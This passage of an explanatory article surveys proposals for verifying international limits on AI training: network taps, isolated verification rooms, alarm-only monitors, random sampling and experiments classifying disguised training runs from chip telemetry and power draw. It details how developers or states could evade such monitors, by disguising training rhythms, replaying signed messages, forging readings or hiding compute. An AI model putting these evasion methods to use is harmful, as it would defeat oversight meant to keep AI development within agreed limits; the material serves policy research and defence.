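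The prover still has to stop the verifier's computers from sending out secrets along with the result. Cankaya relies on optical parts that are simple enough for both sides to inspect. A splitter on the verifier's output lets the prover read exactly what the verifier receives. The simplest kind is little more than glass fibres fused together, and an inspector with a microscope can check it for tampering. A data diode lets light through in only one direction, so the verifier can send challenges into the room but nothing can come back along the same fibre.

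A dishonest computer might still hide data in the timing or wavelength of the light. The prover therefore passes each message through a relay, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and can vary the timing. The relay belongs to the prover and could change the message, so another splitter returns a copy of the relayed message to the verifier's computers for comparison.

Each side also has to secure its own computers, which is difficult because hardware fast enough to run a large model is very complex. Cankaya divides the work between an ordinary AI machine and a small, simple computer. The simple computer sends the AI machine the question but not the prover's claimed answer, then compares the claimed answer with the AI machine's answer itself, so the AI machine can't fake a match.

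Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the room, and then none of the verifier's hardware would handle the prover's plaintext. The proofs are still slow to produce. zkLLM needs about 803 seconds on one chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. But the verifier needs proofs for only a sample of requests, and Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce enough for a daily audit of a fleet of 200,000 chips. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance.

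The fleet in this calculation handles 17 billion requests a day, so even this small percentage means that as many as 4.7 million of them could break the rules without contradicting the audit. The same arithmetic applies to random checks in the isolated room. Sampling is therefore good at exposing large-scale cheating, such as widespread use of an unapproved model, but poor at finding a few dangerous requests. A forbidden training run should be easier to detect, since it would occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

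### Why the building still needs guards

A tap records only the traffic that crosses it. If the prover can move data through a hidden cable, by radio or along the power supply, the hashes no longer cover everything the chips did. The prover might also replace the tap. Cankaya doubts that seals and similar devices will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. Cameras, sensors or vetted guards would therefore continuously monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps and the perimeter of the site. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals.

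The servers can tolerate some hidden transmission. Keeping it below kilobits per second could make undeclared AI work impractical, and is much more achievable than eliminating it. The isolated room needs stricter protection, because the verifier's programmable computers handle the prover's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room may hold only three racks, which makes heavy protection practical. Protecting whole data centres will take new products, because the power-line filters that meet the strictest security standards sell in low volumes and workers mostly assemble and test them by hand.

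The verifier thus receives very little data but needs a continuous physical presence at the site, so a local monitor does not keep outsiders away. The guards and inspectors are also a security risk, because the verifier could use them to get secrets out. Cankaya suggests using teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

### Training runs and undeclared data centres

A customer's request is easier to monitor than a training run because one pod can answer it alone, while the chips in a training run constantly exchange large amounts of data across the cluster. Cankaya describes two options for monitoring training. The monitored boundary could surround the whole cluster, with taps recording what enters and leaves but none of the exchanges between chips. Or the taps could go on the internal links, where they would probably have to record random samples because the traffic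 is so heavy. Engineers are still testing whether simple optical splitters work at those speeds under realistic conditions.

How well the taps can enforce a FLOP cap depends heavily on how many chips each boundary encloses. At the speed in the earlier example, a pod of 300 chips would need about 26 years to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. To pass the cap sooner, a developer would have to combine many pods, and the data exchanged between them would cross the taps. With a single boundary around all 100,000 chips, the cluster could pass the cap in 29 days without its internal traffic crossing any tap. The verifier would then depend more on other evidence, such as the results of repeating parts of the declared training.

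Cankaya suggests a memory test as an optional source of such evidence. The verifier fills the chips' memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces. If the correct pieces come back fast enough, the memory had no space left for anything else. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, during which the pod could not do its normal work.

At best, the system can show what happened in the buildings it covers, so it does not help with chips that the verifier does not know about. One commenter on the draft objected that the system needs, at a minimum, a chip-tracking method that both sides trust, because a government and its companies could otherwise build a secret data centre. The author agreed that this was very important but treated it as out of scope, and thought the solutions were more political than technical. The objection is serious because a government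 hostile enough to justify three separate sets of computers also has the means and motive to hide chips.

The draft also leaves out how to set the system up securely. Cankaya has not settled how to install and power the taps, or where to put the verifier's end of the line. If that end is in the wrong place, the prover might discard hashes before they reach the verifier.

### A data centre that both sides control

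*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar design but moves the checking to a second data centre. The prover's data centre would send out hashes of its work, and the original data would later go to the second site in encrypted form. Both sides would inspect and control that site, preferably in a neutral country, and neither could read the other's data there. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the prover's building, even encrypted.

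The neutral site holds secrets from both sides and its host could seize it, so Harack and colleagues expect that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy its machines' memory. Putting an isolated room in every data centre avoids moving the data, but Cankaya concedes that more rooms mean more places where secrets could leak to the verifier.

The hashes can come from confidential computing, the combination of TEEs and attestation that some leading AI chips already offer, or from special networking hardware. Harack and colleagues think the networking hardware might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, but they also see many unanswered questions about its cost and difficulty at scale. If the two sides can't agree on a single trusted device, two or three independent ones could hash the same traffic. With three, a mismatch could automatically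 alert everyone. This alert would be violation-only, but like the alarm from Cankaya's leak sensors, it would concern only the security of the monitoring.

The rest of the Oxford design reports more than violations. Both sides receive the hashes and every test result, including passes. If an automated test is inconclusive, human assessors could examine part of the data and send out a single bit for each judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that observers outside the site can see. Since nobody can wipe a person's memory, the assessors might have to accept limits on their future employment. In an extreme case, they might live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

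Another proposed variant reverses the logic of violation-only reporting. The prover's hardware locks a newly trained model with two keys, one from each side, and the verifier releases its key only after the model has passed its tests. The prover can't use the model until then, so it has a strong reason to keep the checks running. But the verifier gains the power to withhold a very expensive model during a dispute.

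A complete record of the data crossing a boundary does not show everything the data means, and a determined prover might hide information in outputs that look ordinary. Models that use the internet are especially difficult because they send and receive data as part of their normal work, and Harack and colleagues think the resulting verification problems may be impossible to solve. To find data centres that a state has not declared, they would rely on satellite images, intelligence work and electricity supply data. They still conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with a serious effort.

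### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the US research institute RAND and colleagues, gives more attention to undeclared chips. It divides verification into four questions: whether the developer did the computing it declared, whether that computing followed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether the developer has other chips it never declared. A cheater needs to defeat only the weakest of these checks. A FLOP alarm in a known data centre could help answer the first three questions but not the fourth.

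The paper proposes six layers of verification, any one of which could in principle be enough to answer all four questions. The layers are largely independent, so a flaw in one need not affect the others.

| Layer | What would reach the verifier | What it could leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Results of tests on the chips' own records | Whether the security features have held |
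| Network taps | Results of tests on sampled traffic | What happened beyond the reach of the taps |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | An assessment of whether declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Whether a small workload is hidden in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Whether a small, loyal group kept a secret |
| Interviews with staff | Answers to an agreed range of questions | Whether the staff lied convincingly |
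| National intelligence | Whatever a state's agencies discover | Whether other countries can confirm it |

For the layers that use hardware, developers would declare their models, data and code confidentially. This information would go into secured computers, which would output only a small result, such as a pass or a fail. As in the other two designs, a developer who had followed the rules would still generate a result.

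Whistleblower programmes are closer to violation-only reporting, because employees contact the verifier when they believe something is wrong. But silence could also mean that the employer has suppressed a report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests that employees and the verifier meet regularly in person, which is similar to the steady flow of hashes in Cankaya's system. Whistleblowing works best when many people would have to keep the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, though the companies counted contributors differently. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people may be able to notice a breach.

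The main safeguard against undeclared chips is to track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using inspections and perhaps cameras. Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. Another option is a sealed server that blocks work outside the rules, which would make a secret data centre less useful but would also bring back the risks of blocking. Human sources could also help, because building and running a secret site requires people who might reveal it.

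The hardware layers are the least ready. A tap between servers or chips could fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so it would have to discard most of the data or analyse it immediately. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program. Analogue sensors produce much less data but are less precise, and a system with small margins of error might need one on every chip, or millions in total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states could probably get around the hardware layers until research has advanced substantially. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but it is unclear how reliably they would catch a state determined to cheat.

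## What the absence of a report can prove

A regulator that receives only alarms has to work out what it means when none arrive. Suppose the regulator in the earlier example has received no alarm for a year from the developer with 100,000 chips. The developer may have kept every run below 10²⁶ FLOP. But the monitor may have broken down, or the developer may have disabled it or blocked its messages. A forbidden run may have taken place on other chips. Or the developer may have done something dangerous that the rule doesn't cover.

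How much the regulator can learn from silence depends on how likely an alarm would have been after a breach. Suppose the regulator began the year believing there was a 10% chance of a breach, and the monitor never raises false alarms. If a breach would have led to an alarm nine times out of ten, a silent year lowers that chance to about 1.1%. If it would have done so only half the time, the chance falls to 5.3%, and if the developer can reliably stop the alarm, the chance stays at 10%. The regulator therefore needs evidence that an alarm would have arrived after a breach, which an alarm-only channel can't supply. The remedies researchers have proposed all disclose something about developers who follow the rules, though often very little.

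### A monitor that is broken, disabled or cut off

A broken monitor is the easiest case to detect. If the monitor regularly sent a signed message, such as the "all OK" signal that Petrie and Aarne suggest, the messages would stop when it broke. These messages also reveal how many devices are running and when each one is down, so the verifier could estimate how much computing power the developer has in service.

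A device might keep signing after the sensor that counts operations has failed. To rule that out, the device has to report its own condition through attestation, which also reveals its software version to the verifier. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues that the verifier needs to know the version anyway, because it should treat devices with older software as insecure as soon as the manufacturer has fixed a security flaw.

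A developer who has disabled the monitor could resend old messages showing that it was working. To prevent this, the verifier usually sends a random number that it has never used before (a nonce), which the device must include in its signed reply. An old reply would contain the wrong number. This discloses nothing more about the workload, but the developer has to let outside messages into the data centre. A nonce also doesn't help if someone has copied the device's key, or has tampered with its sensors but not its key.

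Challenges can test the AI chips as well as the monitor. Gloria Z describes having a chip do a quick calculation that uses a particular model's weights. A chip that does not hold those weights in its fast memory can't finish in time. This evidence doesn't depend on the monitor, but it reveals to the verifier which model the chip has loaded. The method is also immature, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

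A blocked channel looks like a broken monitor from outside, but the fault is somewhere along the route, which the developer usually controls. If the monitor sent alarms separately from routine messages showing that it works, the developer could forward the routine messages and withhold the alarms. The verifier can prevent this by requiring a single signed message on a fixed schedule that contains either a pass or a fail. Withholding a fail would then leave a gap. This replaces violation-only reporting with regular verdicts, and a developer who complies loses almost no privacy.

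Commitments need similar protection. Cankaya suggests that his proposed network taps, which send out hashes, also sign a running summary calculated from all the hashes so far. If the developer drops a hash, the next summary will not match what the verifier has received. The summary reveals nothing new, but the number of hashes gives some idea of how much traffic the data centre handles. If developers also gave the verifier labels from their manifests, the verifier could choose more useful records to challenge, but would learn more about ordinary activity.

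With these additions, a developer can't hide a breach by cutting a wire and has to forge convincing messages instead. A gap in the messages still doesn't prove cheating, since cables and power supplies also fail by accident.

### Computing that the monitor does not cover

Even a perfect monitor provides no evidence about chips it does not watch. Gloria Z points out that monitoring can be incomplete even on a known chip, because one server can run several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. One virtual machine could truthfully attest to lawful work while another, invisible to it, runs unmonitored.

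A small gap in accounting for a data centre's computing capacity can be enough for a forbidden training run. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, where 1% of the capacity is unaccounted for. The chips do 10¹⁹ FLOP a second in total, so 1% is 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. At that speed it takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls the calculation very rough.

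The calculation assumes that the hidden chips run at full speed and can work together on one model. At the slower pace of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second used in the earlier example, the same run would take about 289 days. But 1% is a demanding standard. Dean and Larsen estimated that extra measures could limit the error in declared computing to about 6%. If 6% of the capacity in Gloria Z's data centre went unaccounted for, the hidden run would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 19 days. To keep the run below that total for a year, the verifier would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the capacity.

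One way to narrow the gap is to require every registered chip to attest and to use inspections to find unregistered ones. The verifier then knows who owns each chip and where it is. To find hidden work on registered chips, the verifier could compare the declared workloads with power use, network traffic or the chips' performance counters, or repeat some of the declared work to see if the developer has overstated it. Power and traffic could also reveal how the developer divides its computing between training and serving customers, because the two produce different patterns. Performance counters can reveal even secrets held in a TEE, which researchers have used them to extract.

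Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems with no settled design, even for a known data centre. It is harder still for small hidden sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers activity that uses thousands of chips for several months, whereas the hidden 1% in the example is only 100 chips.

### Testing the silence with random samples

A verifier who holds commitments can test whether a silent monitor had good reason to be silent. Suppose 1% of a developer's records are violations, and the check always recognises one. The chance that 300 random records are all clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. Cankaya gives figures for other sample sizes and for a rarer violation:

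| Records checked | Chance of catching at least one if 1% are violations | Chance if 0.1% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

A clean sample of 300 records would be unlikely if 1% or more of all the records were violations. This does not mean that a developer with a clean sample is 95% likely to be honest. If one record in a thousand were a violation, about three in four such samples would still be clean.

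The calculation also assumes that the verifier chooses the records at random after the developer has committed to them, and that the check recognises every violation. A developer who knew the choice in advance could prepare those records and neglect the rest. If the check recognises only half of the violations, the chance of catching one with 300 records drops from 95% to 78%, and the verifier needs about 600 records to get back to 95%.

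Violations must also be common enough for a sample to find them, and the records must cover all the activity. Sampling can therefore show that a monitor has missed violations in the records, but it can't show that the records are complete.

### Why imperfect detection may be enough

Deterring a cheater does not require certainty. Cankaya relies on Aumann and Lindell's cryptography paper *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, which deals with cheaters who want to avoid getting caught. For them, cheating does not pay if

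chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

If the loss from getting caught would be ten times the gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter cheating. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of detection, a cheater who tries seven times has a 52% chance of getting caught at least once. Unlike an open attacker, who can keep trying until an attack works, a covert adversary fails as soon as one attempt is exposed.

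The argument is plausible for companies. Petrie and Aarne expect that the risk of whistleblowers would force a company to limit a secret scheme to a few trusted employees, and that it could tamper only with devices whose absence it could explain, for example by reporting them lost. But they also mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which involved dozens of employees. They think a state could use hundreds of specialists.

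They conclude that a system is secure enough if breaking it would not be worthwhile for most actors. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a historical example, saying that its impromptu inspections made secret violations less worthwhile. This is a poor precedent, because the convention has no inspection regime and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member.

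Each part of the inequality can fail. The chance of detection may be much lower than the designers think, because a state could practise on a copy of the monitoring system and use only the methods that worked. Cankaya replies that the state would still have to get past every layer of the real system at the same time, on every attempt. But a method that works once is likely to work again, so the attempts are not independent and the 52% figure is too optimistic. For an alarm-only monitor, detection also depends on the alarm getting out.

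How much a cheater loses by being caught depends on what happens after detection. If the cheater can pass off half of all detections as malfunctions, the chance of detection needed in the example doubles to 20%. The gain from cheating could also be enormous if a state believes that one forbidden model would give it a decisive lead. The argument does not apply to a state that is ready to break the agreement openly.

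### How an alarm can leak secrets

The developer also has reason to distrust alarms, because a dishonest verifier could use them to steal information. In Cankaya's design, some of the computers that handle the developer's secrets belong to the verifier. Cankaya cites work by Yen and Joye on how such a computer could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong result, which makes the cross-check with the other computers fail, so that no result comes out. The verifier can read that failure as a 1 and a normal result as a 0. An alarm-only channel has the same weakness, since the verifier could read an alarm as a 1 and silence as a 0. Shortening or encrypting the alarm would not prevent this, because the verifier learns the bit from whether the alarm arrives.

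If each fault reveals only one bit, nobody could steal a large model this way, because a model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits. But an encryption key may have only 256 bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question about a developer's plans needs just one.

This is why Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a maximum fault rate, beyond which the developer would have grounds for suspicion. A limit below the rate of ordinary breakdowns would cause disputes over honest faults, while one far above it would let the verifier leak more bits before anyone objects. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage, if any, would be acceptable.

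### What a monitor can decide in advance

Ideally, a monitor would confirm before a program ran that it could not break the rule, but a monitor that looks only at the code will be wrong about some programs or unable to reach a decision. The best-known limit is the halting problem: no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

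Petrie and Aarne consider it unclear how much these limits matter for AI workloads. The theorems are about all possible programs, and many AI workloads are simpler than the general case. If a training run has a fixed number of steps, for example, a monitor can count the operations beforehand. It could also reject any program it can't analyse, though this would block some lawful ones.

The difficulty disappears if the monitor logs operations as the chip performs them, because it then has to follow only what the program does, not everything the program might do. An alarm for a FLOP cap can work this way. But the absence of an alarm then shows only that the run has not passed the cap so far, and it might still do so later.

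### A working monitor with the wrong rule

Even if the monitor works perfectly and covers every chip, the rule may not cover the training runs that matter. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A monitor enforcing the cap in the example would not have sent an alarm about any of these models.

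A cap of 10²⁶ might still have caught some leading models. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing. Vladimir_Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. On that view, the usefulness of a cap depends heavily on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities require. Still, the absence of an alarm would have been a poor guide to whether a developer was advancing the frontier.

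*Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the general point that confirming compliance with a technical limit is separate from showing that the limit addresses the danger. McCandlish likewise argued that regulation should consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

One alternative is to limit a model's pretraining loss, which measures how well it can compress text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. In response, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science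 problems and write code. A monitor that checked only loss would report nothing however much a model improved in that stage. A FLOP count can include both stages, and according to backslashN, Anthropic's counts do.

Another option is to lower the cap. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which McCandlish expects would cover more Claude models. But a lower cap makes completeness harder. In Gloria Z's data centre, the hidden 1% would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but just over three years to reach 10²⁵.

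## Experiments on recognising forbidden training

A monitor that sends only alarms has to determine by itself whether something breaks the rule, because nobody outside sees the evidence. Researchers have tested in detail whether a monitor can distinguish training a model from other uses of a chip. They have done much less work on the judgements most rules would require, such as whether a training run is too large.

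Work of this kind began outside AI governance. In 2019 Gangwal and colleagues used a processor's performance counters to find hidden cryptocurrency mining, and predicted that miners could escape detection only by giving up some of their profit. Ansari describes later classifiers, built on records from MIT's Supercloud computing cluster, that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the cluster's users had no reason to hide what they were doing. In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Two months later Rahman and Tajdari published such a test, which is still the most thorough.

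### Training or not

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads, about 117 hours of chip time. Of these runs, 867 were training, and the researchers had disguised 421 of those as something else. Another 352 were inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer customers. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. The runs used nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200 used in data centres.

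The classifier uses the nine built-in readings described earlier, taken once a second. It splits each recording into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 features of each window, such as the average power draw, how much memory use varies, and whether the pattern repeats. The features go into a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each apply a series of simple tests to them. Together the trees give a probability that the chip is training.

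The repetition matters because a snapshot is often ambiguous. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of chip and compared how much calculation each did per byte it moved to or from memory. In 35% of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training.

Across the whole collection, the classifier correctly classified 98.2% of the 30-second windows. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other windows as training (its false-positive rate). It was almost as accurate with five-second windows. These error rates are per window, so a monitor that sent an alarm after every suspicious window would send a great many false alarms from a large data centre.

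The paper also reports 100% accuracy for new undisguised workloads on hardware represented in the classifier's training data. The 98.2% is lower mainly because it includes the disguised runs, which make up almost half of the training runs. The 100% also seems to apply to new runs of familiar kinds of work. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld each kind of undisguised workload in turn from the classifier's training data, its average accuracy on the withheld kind was 97.6%. That figure is probably the better guide to how accurate the classifier would be when an honest developer starts a new kind of work.

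Unfamiliar hardware reduced accuracy less. With one chip model left out of the training data, the classifier scored 100% on eight of the nine models and at least 99.4% on the other. It did badly only when trained on a single chip model. A classifier trained on one consumer chip was often right less than half the time on data-centre chips. A regulator would therefore need recordings from a range of hardware. All nine models came from Nvidia, so the results don't cover chips designed by Google, Amazon or Huawei. Huawei's chips would matter in an agreement with China.

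The forest produces a probability, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to set it low and accept more false positives, and a cloud company to set it higher to avoid accusing its customers. With violation-only reporting, the parties would have to agree on the cut-off in advance, and the regulator would never see the runs that scored just below it.

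### Detection when the operator hides the training

The researchers produced the disguised runs over five rounds. In each round they invented new ways to hide training, measured how often the existing classifier caught them, and then retrained it. They tried 20 families of disguise. The table gives the range of detection rates in each round, first for the classifier from the previous round, then for one retrained on other disguises but not the one being tested.

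| Round | Classifier from the round before | Retrained classifier, unseen disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, evader knows how the classifier works | 6–100% | 43–87% |

After seeing examples of a particular disguise, the classifier caught every later use of it. For unseen disguises, the average detection rate across all 20 families was 92.2%, and five families stayed below 90%. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the structure of the problem favours the defender, especially for training on several chips at once, which is the case that matters most for governance.

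This conclusion rests on the right-hand column, but a monitor in service may be closer to the left-hand one, because a cheater with a new idea faces a classifier that has seen nothing from that round. The defender recovers by retraining, which requires examples. If the monitor misses a run and sends nothing, the regulator does not know there is anything to learn from. Storing the readings on site for retesting would help, as would paying researchers to keep inventing disguises, but an alarm-only channel provides neither.

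The fifth round deserves more weight than the paper gives it. Rahman and Tajdari call it a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. But a local monitor sits in the developer's own building, and Petrie and Aarne expect some agreements to require a public method anyway. The range of 43 to 87% is weak evidence either way, because it comes from the averages for only two families of disguise. Rahman and Tajdari themselves ask for more rounds with full knowledge of the classifier, which would show whether the defender keeps catching up.

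A forbidden run at the frontier would last for weeks, giving the monitor tens of thousands of windows from each chip instead of one. The extra windows help if the monitor's errors are independent, but they add much less if a disguise works for the same reason in every window.

### Why training is hard to hide

Training a model on a piece of text starts with a forward pass, much like the one used in inference. A backward pass then calculates how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text. An operator can spread out that energy use or train less, but can't train the model this way without the backward pass.

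The argument is sound for a given amount of text, but the nine readings do not include how much text a chip has processed. Inference on three times as much text would use about as much energy as training. Energy alone therefore reveals training only if the verifier knows how much work the chip was supposed to be doing, for example from a declaration. Otherwise the classifier depends on how the work varies over time.

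Training proceeds in regular steps, each ending with an update to the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update was the clearest sign of training. They expect memory speed to limit the update, which makes the chip briefly quieter than in the rest of the step. Chips that train one model together must also keep exchanging results, and Rahman and Tajdari attribute their high detection rates on several chips to this traffic. However, their nine readings don't measure the fast links between chips, so the classifier presumably detected the traffic through its effects on those readings.

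Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways to hide the rhythm. In the four models for which they list the slowdown, these cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. If the same losses applied to the 29-day run in the earlier example, it would take between 40 and 94 days. A company racing its competitors might find that delay unacceptable, but a government that wanted one forbidden model badly enough might accept it.

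The categories of training that Rahman and Tajdari list do not include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. Much of that stage is inference, because the model is generating attempts. Their non-training work also left out serving many users at once. Large AI data centres ordinarily do this, so a monitor would have to spot training against that background.

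The largest machine in the study had eight chips, compared with 100,000 in the example. Rahman and Tajdari think that training across many machines will remain distinctive because it needs so much communication. That is plausible, but the only building-scale evidence comes from simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for training in the electricity supply of a whole facility. Chips that train a model together work in step, so the facility's power draw rises and falls with them, and their method tracks the frequency of these swings as it changes.

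When training was not disguised, the method caught at least 96% of simulated runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight disguises tested defeated it, and at its strongest that disguise hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small real training runs, the same disguise required 93 to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. Ansari had pointed out in April that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use, and this study now gives them for a simulated building.

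### When the chip's own readings can't be trusted

All of Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the operator cannot forge the chip's readings. They checked the readings for unintentional error by comparing them with a plug-in power meter during 49 workloads on a desktop computer. For ordinary work, the two rose and fell by almost the same number of watts. In some of the disguised runs, the meter also recorded extra activity elsewhere in the computer that the chip's readings missed. These comparisons do not address forgery, and Rahman and Tajdari rely on protected hardware of the kind that flexHEG's designers propose to prevent it.

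Gargiulo and Kulp avoid the problem by measuring from outside. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second, for five seconds at a time. Their classifier used 930 recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. It distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

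The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote the rule specifically for that disguise, so the result is not evidence about how well the method would detect new ones.

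The comparison with inference was also easier than it would be in practice, because the inference recordings include only the stage in which a model reads its input, not the slower stage in which it writes an answer piece by piece. Since the probe must stay in place and out of the operator's control, the researchers expect that the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

A probe this fast could also reveal a developer's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover a neural network's design and weights. A developer would therefore have good reason to insist that the recordings never leave the site, and sending out only an alarm would meet that concern. However, the verifier may not need such detailed recordings, since accuracy fell only to about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256.

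*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* makes the more pessimistic assumption that neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, rather than reading any counters. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes late.

The paper tests four kinds of puzzle. One is a trial-and-error search that keeps many of the chip's circuits busy. Another is a chain of calculations that the chip can only do in order. A third multiplies large matrices, so it competes for the circuits that AI models use most.

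The last is a memory test like the one Cankaya suggests. Random data fills much of the chip's fast memory, and the verifier sends challenges at unpredictable moments. On an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data sat in the host computer's memory. When the researchers loaded a model with 72 billion parameters, part of the block no longer fitted in the fast memory, and the answers were clearly delayed.

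This method works without trusted hardware, but the experiments only show that it can tell when a chip is busy, not whether the chip is training, because the competing AI workloads were all inference. The experiments also had no formal cut-off, so there are no false-positive or false-negative rates. The first three puzzles use extra power and noticeably slow down customers' work. The memory test hardly slows anything, but it takes up memory that an honest developer would want for its own models. It seems best suited to chips that are supposed to be idle.

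### From training to forbidden training

Even if Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked perfectly in the data centre with the 10²⁶ FLOP cap, it would report "training" throughout a lawful run and its output would not change if the run passed the cap. Recognising training is enough only where training itself is forbidden, which is not the case under most rules. It could be forbidden on chips that a developer has set aside for serving customers. For example, MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict training above certain sizes while leaving inference free, and a verifier would then want to know that the serving chips were only being used for inference.

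**Size.** The most direct experiment on the size of a run is very small. A research summary on LessWrong, *estimating llm training flops on the nvidia jetson orin nano*, describes a program that estimates training FLOP from power and memory readings on a hobbyist's circuit board. It works roughly as follows:

estimated FLOP = (energy used − energy for moving data − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per operation

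The energy used is what the board draws above its idle level, and the author fits the other quantities to workloads with known FLOP counts. In 200 random splits of 21 sample workloads, the estimates were off by 4.5% on average. But in 59% of the splits, the estimate for at least one workload was off by more than 10%.

An error of 10% would matter near a cap. A lawful run of 0.92 × 10²⁶ FLOP could register as 1.01 × 10²⁶ and set off an alarm, while a forbidden run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ could register as 0.95 × 10²⁶ and pass. Adding up many chips would cancel random errors, but not a calibration error they all shared. The author has not yet tested the estimator on data-centre hardware, against anyone trying to fool it, or for telling whether a run is above or below a threshold. The sample workloads used a single number format and random text. According to Ansari, the on-chip meter that would count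 operations directly still has no working prototype.

*Wave* (2026) concerns a different kind of size, that of the model a chip is running. It uses detailed performance counters to check whether a model in service is at least, or at most, as large as its operator claims. The tests, on three types of Nvidia chip, used claims a quarter above or below the true size. According to Rahman and Tajdari, its accuracy is 87 to 93%, but collecting the counters adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. That might be tolerable for spot checks, but not for continuous monitoring. Enforcing a rule about training FLOP would also require knowing the length of the run, which can't be worked out from the model's size.

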